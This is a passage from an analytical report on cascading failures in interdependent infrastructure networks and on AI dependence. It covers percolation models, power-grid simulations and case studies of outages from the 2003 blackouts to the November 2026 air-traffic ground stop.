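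Every data centre needs electricity, so AI fits the case where all of B needs A, with the power grid as A and a network of AI systems as B. If no substation needs AI, a power failure can stop the AI systems, but their loss does no further harm to the grid. As more substations come to need AI, failures can spread back to the grid and start another round. In the model, the final collapse is sudden if more than about 21% of substations need AI.

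At exactly that level of coupling, with k = 4, the AI network would dwindle to nothing once the grid had lost about 54% of its nodes, while around 20% of the grid kept working. If every substation needed AI, both networks would disappear after the grid lost 39% of its nodes. The independent substations therefore soften the collapse and raise the amount of damage the grid can take, and some of them keep working after the AI network is gone.

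It would be a mistake to use 21% as a safety standard. Failures still pass back and forth below that level, and enough damage still destroys the AI network. The number also changes with the arrangement. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, considered random networks that depend on each other equally, with the initial damage striking both. They found that the critical share of dependent nodes is

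q = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

The threshold is 50% for k = 4 and about 64% for k = 10, so better-connected networks can tolerate more dependence before the collapse becomes abrupt.

### Networks laid out in space

Power lines and water mains mostly join places that are near each other, but random networks link nodes regardless of distance. Bashan and colleagues therefore represented such systems as lattices, in which each node links only to its four nearest neighbours, like corners in a street grid. Each dependent node still relied on a partner chosen at random from anywhere in the other lattice.

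In paired lattices the safe range disappeared, and any share of dependent nodes above zero led to an abrupt collapse. As a single lattice nears its own threshold, its largest cluster shrinks more and more steeply with each further loss, so a small extra loss in one lattice does a lot of damage in the other, which sends even more damage back. When every node depended on a partner, the pair collapsed after each lattice had lost about 17% of its nodes at random, compared with 41% for a lattice on its own.

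The distance between nodes that depend on each other also matters. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) reviews models of two lattices in which each node depends on a partner in the other lattice, within a fixed distance. If that distance is short, damage in one lattice causes damage in the same area of the other, and the collapse remains gradual. Beyond a critical distance, a hole that opens by chance can spread until the entire system has collapsed.

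In some conditions, the system can withstand scattered damage but not the same kind of damage concentrated in one hole. Gross and colleagues describe a critical radius beyond which such a hole grows without limit instead of staying where it is. This radius does not increase with the size of the network, so an accident big enough to bring down a small region's network could also bring down a whole country's if it were built the same way.

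For the city's water system, this means the software's location matters. A controller inside the pumping station depends on the local power supply, which the pumps need anyway. If the same software runs in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, a flood there can stop the city's pumps. Remote computing also has advantages, such as surviving a flood in the city, but the lattice models do not compare these with the added risk.

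Nobody can test these models decisively on a real country's infrastructure, but Gross and colleagues report a laboratory test using two superconducting networks, stacked with a layer between them that carried heat but no current. Each network lost its superconductivity gradually when warmed separately, but the two lost it abruptly when stacked, because each part that stopped superconducting gave off heat that affected the other network. This is good evidence that the mathematics can describe a physical system, but we can infer little from it about substations, which have operators and safety equipment.

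Real pairs of networks may also resemble each other more than the models assume. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (Radicchi, 2015) criticised earlier work for relying on infinitely large networks with artificial structures, and developed a method that starts from the actual list of links. If two networks share most of their links, the collapse is gradual, because damage cuts off much the same nodes in both and sets off fewer new failures. If they share few links, the collapse can be abrupt, even in networks of ordinary size. Radicchi found gradual transitions in the human protein network and a roundworm's nervous system. The review *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016) adds the example of air routes between major US airports.

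Researchers disagree about how much networks must overlap for collapse to be gradual rather than abrupt. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024), another review, reports that one group found collapse stays abrupt unless the networks are identical, while a second found it becomes gradual once the overlap passes a critical level. The disagreement matters for power grids because communication cables often follow power lines. An AI system's layout is less likely to match that of the system it controls.

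### Choosing which nodes can run alone

If making nodes independent is expensive, an operator will want to know which ones need it most. In *Towards designing robust coupled networks* (2011), Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them. For two random networks with an average of four links per node, avoiding an abrupt collapse required making about 40% of nodes independent if they were picked at random, but about 10% if the best-connected nodes were picked.

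Schneider and colleagues found that in networks made of separate districts, choosing nodes by betweenness worked better than choosing them by number of links. A node's betweenness is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that run through it. For example, if a single main connects two districts that each have a dense network of pipes, the junctions at either end of the main may have few links, but much of the flow between the districts passes through them.

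It also matters which network's hubs the planner chooses. When accidents always began in A and the planner could only make both nodes in a pair independent of each other, choosing pairs with hubs in A hardly helped, because the original accident could still hit those hubs. Choosing pairs with hubs in B helped a lot, because an accident in A could no longer make those hubs fail. They kept B connected, so less damage spread back to A. For a grid whose substations are prone to storms, this suggests giving backup power first to the computers that hold the communication network together.

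Schneider and colleagues tried the method on a map of Italy's power grid and its communication system, with 310 power stations and 39 servers. In their simulation, 14 servers failed at random. Making four well-chosen servers independent considerably reduced the number of other nodes that failed.

These figures assume that nodes labelled autonomous can actually run on their own. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that protective arrangements that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or suppliers. For example, a planner's map would show a backup generator as independent, but if the generator needed a remote licence check before starting, it would fail along with everything else.

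### The objection from the Polish power grid

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that connecting two systems can reduce the risk of cascading failure. Engineers usually connect networks because the connection does something useful, but the model of Buldyrev and colleagues includes only the harm it does. Research based on that model, taken at face value, therefore suggests that connecting two systems is a mistake.

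Power grids also fail differently than the simple models assume. When a power line goes down, its current immediately shifts to other routes. That can overload a line hundreds of kilometres away, and if that line fails, the current shifts again. A long cascade can therefore happen within a single grid, without a second network. Someone who sees the overload in time can stop the cascade by reducing demand or generation.

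Korkali and colleagues built a simulation that includes these flows, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. They added a communication network by copying the grid's layout and moving 10% of the links at random, then varied the share of the grid's nodes connected to it from none to all. Once every simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements from the nodes it could reach, calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sent out the instructions.

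They tried three versions of the communication link:

| Version | When a grid node loses power | When a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Its communication node keeps running on batteries | Does not arise from power failures | Grid becomes sturdier |
| Intermediate | Its communication node may fail, and is more likely to if more of the local demand has been cut | The grid node runs on local controls, out of the control centre's reach | Grid becomes sturdier, though less than in the ideal version |
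| Vulnerable | Its communication node can fail too | Generation and demand at the grid node shut down at once | Grid becomes weaker |

For each setting, Korkali and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and counted how often the grid could still meet at least half of its original demand. After a random loss of 5% of nodes, more coupling improved the result in the ideal and intermediate versions, up to full coupling, but worsened it in the vulnerable version. When they ran the model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same network, every increase in coupling made the result worse.

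The difference comes from what a node loses when its partner fails. In the intermediate version, a substation without communication loses the control centre's help but keeps supplying electricity, so it is no worse off than if it had never been connected. The substations that still have communication can help stop overloads from spreading. In the vulnerable version, a substation without communication cannot run at all, and this harm outweighs the benefit of controlling overloads. An earlier version of the study by Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) found that the harm was only slight when measured by the average share of demand the grid still met, instead of by how often the grid met at least half.

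The Polish grid also shows that the original formula can fit a real system badly. The grid has 2,886 lines between 2,383 nodes, so its average degree is about 2.42, below the formula's minimum of 2.4554. Two random networks this sparse, each fully dependent on the other, would have no large working cluster even before an accident. Yet sparse power grids work every day. Their links are not random, their communication networks follow similar routes, and a substation does not stop the moment it loses contact with its computer.

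Even the standard example, Italy's 2003 blackout, is doubtful, because later accounts suggest that communication failures prolonged the blackout but did not spread it. Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, concluded that there was still no convincing evidence that cascades in a power grid set off cascades in other infrastructure. Vespignani warned in 2010 that the model was highly stylised, because infrastructure carries flows and its failures depend on more than which nodes are connected.

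Korkali and colleagues caution that their result comes from simulations, and that a particular grid with particular communications would behave differently. In some of the earlier models they review, the ideal level of coupling was between none and full. In others, connecting two networks made each less likely to fail separately but increased the risk that both would fail together. Operators would find it hard to rule out this last possibility from experience, because they would see the benefit often and a joint failure very rarely.

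The objection refutes the claim that coupling always makes systems more fragile, but the cascade still occurs in the vulnerable version. Both results suggest that it is more useful to ask whether a service can carry on in some form after losing its partner than how many connections it has.

### If one of the networks is a layer of AI systems

In the city, the effect of losing the pump software could change over time without anyone altering the network. When the software is new, the pumps still have pressure switches, and the crew knows how to set them. If the software stops then, the water system loses some efficiency but keeps running, as in Korkali's intermediate version. Once the switches have rusted and the crew has retired, losing the software would stop the pumps, as in the vulnerable version, even though a map of the system would look the same.

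Korkali and colleagues called the vulnerable version unrealistic because grid engineers take care to prevent it, using batteries and local controls that need no communication. That reasoning applies to AI only where somebody builds and maintains equivalent safeguards. The simulated control centre also always chooses the best action for the measurements it has. The simulation does not cover an AI system that sends a wrong instruction while appearing to work normally. It also does not let the operator respond to better control by running the lines closer to their limits, which would use up some of the added safety.

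AI systems also differ from the communication network in being open to common-cause failures. In the network model of Buldyrev and colleagues, each node has its own partner, and one partner's failure doesn't make another's more likely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, points out that many operators may share one underlying AI model, so a fault in it could affect them all. Such a failure could provide the initial damage for a cascade.

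The equation for coupled networks can combine the two dangers. Suppose every node in a service network needs an AI system and every AI system needs a service node, with k = 4 and each supplier's customers scattered at random. If four suppliers have equal shares and a bad update stops one of them, 25% of nodes fail immediately and about 64% still work after the failures spread. With only two equal suppliers, the same mistake stops 50% of nodes and the whole system collapses. If shares are unequal, any supplier with more than about 39% of the market could bring down everything. Having more suppliers also means more chances for one of them to make a mistake, so the four-supplier system would fail more often, but the failures would be partial.

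These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Real customers of one supplier may be clustered in one region or industry, and most will not stop completely when the AI does. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (Di Muro, Valdez and colleagues, 2017) models nodes that can have several suppliers and need only a minimum number of them. This model would better describe a utility that keeps two AI systems and can run on either.

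The same calculation applies when people switch AI systems off on purpose, because a node that has lost its partner stops whether the partner broke down or was shut down deliberately. In the fully coupled example, a government that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model running 40% of the AI systems could not turn it off all at once without losing the entire service. Like the mayor, it would be able to stop the system but unable to cope with the consequences. It might still withdraw the model in stages, replacing each part before removing the next, if the flaw allowed that much time.

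Failures that spread quickly could be harder to stop. *SoK* contrasts physical failures, which can take hours to spread and leave operators time to respond, with failures that pass between AI systems at the speed of software. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, adds that one agent's mistake can spread to others that rely on its output, and that people watching one layer of a system may not notice an error in another. The paper recommends spare capacity both within and between layers. *SoK* acknowledges that evidence of such cascades is sparse, so for now the argument rests mostly on how these systems are built.

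### Repair, adaptation and accountability

In the original model, a failed node never comes back. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) adds repair crews, who restore each failed node at the edge of the largest surviving cluster with a certain probability. If that probability is above a critical value, the crews overtake the cascade and the system recovers completely; below that value, it still collapses. A 40% loss, which is fatal in the original model, is therefore survivable if repair is likely enough.

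But repair crews also depend on other networks, since they need passable roads, fuel and working phones. Danziger and Barabási call this recovery coupling, and unlike the simpler cascades, it shows up clearly in data. They recorded more than five million US power outages in 2019. The number of repairs usually rose in proportion to the number of outages, but it fell well short of that after severe storms.

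A shortage of crews could also explain the shortfall, so the researchers looked at a storm that flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. After ten hours, 40% of outages within 5 km of a flooded road were still unrepaired, compared with under 5% of those more than 30 km away. A general shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere, so this suggests that the flooded roads were largely responsible for the delays.

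Danziger and Barabási put this into a model with a simple rule:

repair rate = r × (1 − α × share of the nearby support network that is down)

Here r is the normal repair rate, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much repair depends on the other network. If α is 0, the system eventually recovers from any amount of damage. If α is 1, each network needs the other for its repairs, and a large enough disaster can leave both unable to recover. For example, flooded roads need electric pumps to drain them, but the crews who restore power need dry roads. The model then has two stable states with the same damage and normal repair rates, one in which most things work and one in which nothing does.

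This is the closest network models come to the fourth step of the chain, the loss that nobody repairs. But the trap is complete only when α is exactly 1. If crews have a little fuel, a few radios and a boat, the repair rate never falls to zero, and help from outside the affected area would have the same effect. A collapse is therefore permanent only if every means of repair, everywhere, depends on something that is broken at the same time. For AI, the equivalent would be a world in which engineers could not diagnose a failed AI system without another AI system that had also failed. The engineers' own skill is therefore part of the repair network.

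The models also keep the pattern of dependence fixed while the failure unfolds, but people ration water, reroute lorries and use equipment in ways its designers never intended. Because the calculation begins with a finished network and ends when the failures stop, it also leaves out changes people make between failures. After a bad outage, they may spend money on making the most important nodes independent, which would help the system withstand more damage next time. They may also close backup plants to save money after a long quiet period, leaving the system more vulnerable.

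Most importantly, the models count a node as working if it is connected. The city's dispatch system would count as working even while it neglected the outlying districts. If 56% of nodes still work after an accident, the models don't show how many of those still respond to the people they serve. Modellers could in principle also require that residents or officials can still change what a node does. They would then need to know which decisions people can still influence, which a map of cables and power lines doesn't show.

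## Case reports: blackouts and digital outages that spread

Network models leave out most of what operators do during a failure. Official investigations provide some of this information, including what set off an outage, what people in the control room knew, what they tried, and how long repairs took. After a large blackout, engineers can often reconstruct events to the second from automatic recordings. Accounts of digital outages are less complete, since sometimes the only detailed one is written by the company whose systems failed.

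This evidence bears mostly on the second step of the chain, in which a link fails, and partly on the third, in which people try to replace it. Almost all of these systems ran on conventional software, and AI first appears in these cases in November 2026.

### Italy, September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues presented Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 as a real example of their two-network cascade. The official report from UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes a different sequence (*Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout*, 2004).

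At 03:00 that Sunday, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity, much of it through the Swiss Alps. Power lines lengthen and sag as they heat up. At 03:01 a heavily loaded Swiss line sagged so close to a tree that current jumped to it, and the line shut off. Its current shifted to neighbouring lines and pushed one of them, the San Bernardino line, to about 110% of its normal capacity. A line can carry an overload for a while because the metal takes time to heat. UCTE calculated that this one could do so for about 15 minutes.

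The Swiss coordination centre had one operator on shift, and nobody there knew about the 15-minute limit. Attempts to reconnect the first line failed, the last of them at 03:08. At 03:11 the centre phoned the Italian control room in Rome and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts, roughly 1% of Italian demand. The control room had done so by 03:21, but the 15 minutes had already run out, and the cut was too small anyway. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line also sagged too close to a tree and shut off. The remaining lines into Italy could not carry the extra load, and about 12 seconds later Italy was disconnected from the rest of the European grid. Italian power stations began to shut down, and the country's whole grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

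A much larger reduction was possible because Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill into reservoirs. Turning off the pumps near the Swiss lines was the appropriate response to losing the first line. The two control centres did this for each other in emergencies, but they had no written procedure for it. After the same two Swiss lines failed in September 2000, Switzerland, France and Italy had adopted a procedure for warning each other by fax, but nobody sent a fax this time.

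UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout: the failed reconnection, the lack of urgency about the overload and the inadequate request to Rome, the instability of the Italian system once it was cut off, and how companies managed trees near the lines. UCTE does not list a breakdown of communications equipment. The telephone worked, but the people using it didn't know how little time they had. This supports the doubts about using the Italian blackout as an example of a cascade between two networks. The blackout is a better example of overloads spreading within a single grid, as in the simulations by Korkali and colleagues.

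UCTE also explains that growing international trade in electricity had led operators to run the grid ever closer to its limits, a factor those simulations left out. Computerised control was one of the improvements that had made the grid more capable, and operators had used some of that capability to send more power across borders instead of keeping it as a safety margin.

Most of northern Italy had power again before 08:00, the centre around noon and the rest of the mainland by 17:00. Power returned to Sicily by 21:40, and the last customer was without it for more than 18 hours. A dead grid is hard to restart because power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Some stations can keep running by supplying only themselves when the grid fails, and others can start with no outside supply, which engineers call a black start. UCTE concluded that recovery might have been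 faster if more stations had managed either. Stations that can do so correspond to the autonomous nodes in the network models.

### The silent alarm in Ohio, August 2003

Six weeks earlier, a blackout had cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated the blackout and traced its origin to FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio.

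FirstEnergy's operators relied on software to alert them when a line or other equipment failed. At about 14:14 on 14 August, the alarm program stalled without notifying them. The program's main server failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators whether alarms were coming through. For over an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computer system was not working properly.

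During that time, three major lines shut off after touching overgrown trees, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three were carrying less than their rated load. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no matching signs on their own system and did not act. A regional coordinator in Indiana was supposed to provide a second check, but its analysis tool was also out of use for much of the afternoon, at first because someone had turned off its automatic updates while fixing a data problem and forgotten to turn them back on.

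Shortly before 16:06, another major line failed in Ohio, and after that no one could stop the cascade. Most of the collapse happened within a few minutes. More than 500 generating units shut down. The task force estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed would have prevented the cascade. That would have meant deliberately blacking out many local customers, which operators are unlikely to do when they believe the grid is healthy.

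FirstEnergy still had its legal authority, its trained staff and its ability to disconnect customers, but these were useless because it could no longer see what was happening on its grid. Seeing is the first part of effective control, and the same failure is a risk wherever people depend on one system to watch another. If a city's staff judge the state of their pipes from an AI system's alerts, they need some way to tell whether a lack of alerts means that the pipes are fine or that the system has stopped working, such as a test alarm every few minutes.

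Some parts of the United States waited up to four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Recovery was easier because an area around the hydroelectric plants on the Niagara and St Lawrence rivers had kept power, and engineers used it to restore power to much of New York and Ontario.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, Spanish and Portuguese operators had almost no time to act, unlike the operators in Switzerland and Ohio, who had time but did not use it well. ENTSO-E, the current association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026.

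A grid has to keep its voltage within a certain range as well as supply enough energy. If the voltage rises too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage. But power stations also help hold the voltage down, so each disconnection can push it higher and cause others. The whole grid can fail this way even if the protective equipment at each station works as intended.

The panel's earlier factual report, from October 2025, gives the timing. In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by, among other things, reducing exports to France and bringing more lines into use, but these steps also tended to raise the voltage. The final sequence went as follows:

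- From 12:32:00, voltage climbed while small generators reduced their output or disconnected.
- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking several power plants with it.
- Between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18, more plants dropped out across southern and western Spain and in Segovia.
- By 12:33:21, the grid had lost step with the rest of Europe and the lines to France had disconnected.
- At 12:33:24, the Spanish and Portuguese systems had collapsed.

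The sequence took about 84 seconds, the last 27 of them after the loss of the transformer. That left no time for a phone call like the one the Swiss operator made to Rome. People can control a cascade this fast only in advance, through the equipment they install and the rules and settings they choose.

The panel found that several factors combined to cause the blackout. ENTSO-E lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. Removing one of these might have prevented the blackout, but it was the first event of its kind and nobody had recognised the combination as dangerous. The panel concluded that existing technology could deal with the problems, so the obstacle was a lack of foresight and coordination.

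Within about half an hour, lines from France and Morocco, where the grids had stayed up, were supplying power to the edges of Spain. Hydroelectric plants in Spain and Portugal, meanwhile, made black starts, which means they restarted without outside power. Portugal's transmission grid was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. The blackout also disrupted mobile phone service, which deteriorated during the afternoon as batteries at the masts ran down, but the phone failures did not contribute to the grid's collapse, which had already happened.

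### Canada's Rogers outage, July 2022

Electricity companies expect to need a way to restart without electricity, but Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, had not made similar preparations to repair its network while the network was down. Xona Partners, a consulting firm, investigated the outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator and published its findings in 2024.

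On 8 July 2022, during a network upgrade, Rogers staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information, the data that tells routers where to send traffic, could reach the routers at the centre of the network. At 04:45 the excess information overwhelmed those routers and they crashed. Home internet, mobile and business services all ran through the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service at the same time. The company had first rated the upgrade as high risk. After the early phases went well, its scoring system lowered the rating, and the change that caused the outage received less scrutiny.

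Engineers would normally have logged in to the routers through a separate management network, but that network also ran through the failed core, so they could not connect remotely or read the error logs. Many of them also used Rogers for their phones and home internet, and could not easily reach each other. The company had to send out SIM cards from rival networks so that staff could talk. Engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause, and the outage lasted about 26 hours for most customers.

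A phone with no network at all can usually make an emergency call through another company's mast. During the Rogers outage, the company's masts kept transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. The fallback would have worked better if the masts had shut down too. Interac, which handles Canadian debit payments, also failed across the country because it relied on Rogers, so even people whose banks had nothing to do with Rogers could not pay by card.

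The remedies were fairly ordinary. Rogers built a management network that did not depend on its core network and began separating its mobile and fixed-line systems. Canada's large telecommunications companies agreed to carry each other's emergency calls and help each other in a major outage. Interac added another supplier.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

In the Rogers case, people made the change that caused the outage. At Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, two copies of the same automated program interfered with each other, according to the company's summary of the failure.

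The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia that many other services use. To reach it, computers look up its address in the internet's directory, the domain name system. One program regularly made a new plan for which addresses the directory should contain. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, carried out the plans. They worked independently so that the directory would stay up to date even if one or two failed.

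Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the following happened:

1. One copy became unusually slow while applying an old plan. It had already checked that the plan was newer than the one in use.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy finished and overwrote the new plan with the old one. Its earlier check was no longer valid.
4. The second copy's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and the directory entry became empty.
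5. This left the records in a state that the programs could not repair, so engineers had to restore them by hand.

Each copy was following its instructions. The failure happened because events occurred in an order the designers had not allowed for. Running three copies protected the service against one kind of failure but made this one possible.

Engineers identified the directory problem in about 50 minutes and restored the database in just under three hours, but the outage continued. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers needed the database to keep its records up to date. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many expired records at once that tasks timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually slowed the flow of new requests and restarted some of the machines, and service returned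 to normal in the early afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began.

Some of the engineers' own tools also relied on the database, so they had to get these working before they could make the other repairs. Afterwards Amazon turned off the automated address programs around the world until it could fix them. It could do this because the service could run without them for a while, an option that the mayor who wants to turn off the dispatch system does not have.

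### The US air-traffic shutdown of November 2026

At about 15:30 Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radar and radio links became unreliable across much of the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that departures resumed at 20:15. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the September 2001 attacks.

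Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress. Technicians tried and failed to install a new device at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, the device still would not work properly with the network because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line. A technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The flood spread through the network and disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, at times affecting both their main and backup lines.

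The companies describe the fault differently. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the device installed at the site, replied that the device had worked "exactly as it was configured", as Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that poor monitoring of the network had contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. These accounts can all be true. They differ mainly over who is to blame, and each company has an interest in the answer. They agree that an equipment change led to a flood of messages that older equipment couldn't handle, and none of them names AI as a contributing factor.

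The FAA measured the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a modest load for modern equipment. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*). The FAA then turned off the relevant function on about 60 similar routers.

Controllers can normally switch to a backup radio within a minute, but that is designed for local faults and was less useful when the flood also reached backup lines. The fallback that worked was to stop flying, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. In Daily Baltic's *Digital dependence can disrupt society without AI or hackers* (2026), the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port points out that people, not the router, stopped air traffic, because they judged it unsafe to carry on with unreliable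 information. They could tell that something was wrong, they had the authority and means to stop, and the country could tolerate the result. The disruption was still large. Scribner reports an FAA figure of more than 12,000 cancelled flights, and Burke gives a total of nearly 10,000.

Aircraft can wait at the gate overnight when software fails, but few essential services can stop as safely. A city, for example, has to keep supplying water until the software is reliable again.

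### Whether AI caused the outages of November 2026

The ground stop came during a run of failures at well-known organisations, and many people suspected a common cause. In their column *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that the most likely explanation was a first wave of unintended consequences from increasingly powerful AI. But in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said the outages were cascading failures of a kind that had existed for decades and had nothing to do with AI writing code.

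The question is easier to answer one outage at a time. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the organisations' explanations, and later statements have added to some of them.

| Outage | Explanation so far | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Hidden software defect that appeared under heavy load | None, according to Microsoft |
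| Air traffic control, 13 November | Installation of new network equipment | None in the official accounts |
| United Airlines, 16 November | An unspecified technology problem | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug affecting internal hardware systems | Unknown |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Unknown |
| Marriott, 17 November | An unspecified technical problem | Unknown |
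| National Security Agency, 17 November | Systems that did not restart after security patching | Indirect: AI had helped to find the flaws |

The Microsoft failure is the best documented of the company outages. Microsoft (2026) explained that servers handling connections to its email service had a defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto them, and North America reached its busiest time of day. None of these would normally have caused trouble, but they happened together. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic to others, increasing the load on those. The Swiss power lines had failed in much the same way. The defect had been present since a software change in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365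 outage on a dormant July bug*, and the outage reached 74 countries. For some customers it lasted just under a day, as Redmond (2026) notes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that stopped.

The United outage lasted a little over 90 minutes, according to ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026). The airline saw no sign of a cyberattack, but that does not identify the cause.

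The outage at the National Security Agency is the clearest case of AI playing any part. In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations rushed to patch the flaws before criminals could use them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had left some systems unable to restart, including at the agency. VandeHei and Allen also cite a report that bank executives had told lawmakers that rushed patching contributed to some of the outages. A similar explanation is therefore plausible for a bank such as JPMorgan Chase, but the bank has described only a software bug.

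Good evidence shows that AI contributed indirectly to at least one outage, by uncovering flaws faster than people could safely fix them. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested AI-written code as another cause of failures, but no organisation has confirmed this. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI system running one of these services failed or acted against its operators. VandeHei and Allen attribute the ground stop, the largest disruption in their list, to the replacement of old wiring, so it does not support their general explanation.

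AI could still contribute to loss of control through dependence indirectly, by leading organisations to change their systems more often. Many digital outages start when somebody changes a working system. Rogers was upgrading its core, the FAA's contractor was installing new equipment, and Apple was updating its software. More frequent changes could make outages more common, even in services that do not use AI. David Woods, a systems engineer, told Walker that organisations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests while pushing complex systems to run faster and more cheaply. AI could also prevent outages by testing changes and finding defects such as Microsoft's before they do harm. A few weeks of outages are not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

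### Cascades and common causes

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Each one crashed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had failed, which makes this an almost pure common-cause failure.

| Failure | How it spread | Failed thing that repair needed | Time to restore service |
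|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Cascade within the grid | Electricity to restart power stations | Up to 4 days; rolling cuts in Ontario for over a week |
| Italy, 2003 | Cascade within the grid | Electricity to restart power stations | 18 hours for the last customer |
| Rogers, 2022 | Overload of the core, then a common cause for every service using it | Management network and staff phones | About 26 hours |
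| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Common cause | The crashed computers' own update system | About 10 days for 99% of computers |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Cascade within the grid | Electricity to restart power stations | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
| Amazon, 2025 | Cascade between internal systems, then a common cause for customers | Some internal tools | More than 14 hours |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Cascade between servers, then a common cause for customers | None reported | Just under a day for some customers |
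| US air traffic, 2026 | Cascade of messages through one network | None reported | Under 5 hours until flights resumed |

The three blackouts are clearly cascades. The digital failures are harder to classify, because a cascade inside a supplier can be a common-cause failure for its customers. Inside Amazon, a fault in the directory disabled the database, which then disabled the system that managed the servers. For a bank and a games company that both rented those servers, this was a common-cause failure. Neither company's failure caused the other's, and neither could have protected itself by disconnecting from the other.

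Isolating the source can stop a cascade, as L3Harris did when it blocked traffic from two sites, but it is little help against a common cause that has already reached everyone. In that case, people need an alternative that does not share the fault, which is why the rival companies' SIM cards were so useful to Rogers.

None of these reports describes a two-way cascade like those in the percolation models. The Spanish phone network failed after the grid did, and debit payments failed after the Rogers network did, but neither failure then made the original one spread. Two-way cascades could still happen, but this mechanism, the most dramatic in the theory, has less support from experience than two simpler ones: overload within a single network, and many customers relying on a single supplier.

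### Repairs that rely on what has failed

In six of the eight failures, repair relied at least partly on what had failed. The effect ranged from minor to severe. Amazon's engineers temporarily lost some of their tools and worked around the problem. At Rogers, the loss of the management network was a main reason staff took so long to find the cause.

In the CrowdStrike outage, repairing the damage took much longer than correcting the fault. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which prevented other computers from crashing. But many of the affected computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to fix them one at a time, either in person or by talking users through the repair. Ten days later, the company estimated that about 99% of its systems were back online. An organisation with thousands of computers and only a few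 technicians had to wait much longer than one that still employed a large support staff.

In each case, people restored the failed system with help from outside it. French and Moroccan power lines helped restart Spain's grid, and surviving hydroelectric plants helped restore power in New York and Ontario. This is consistent with Danziger and Barabási's model of recovery. In practice, the cases differed in how quickly people could reach the outside help. Grid operators had planned for black starts, however imperfectly, while Rogers had to improvise.

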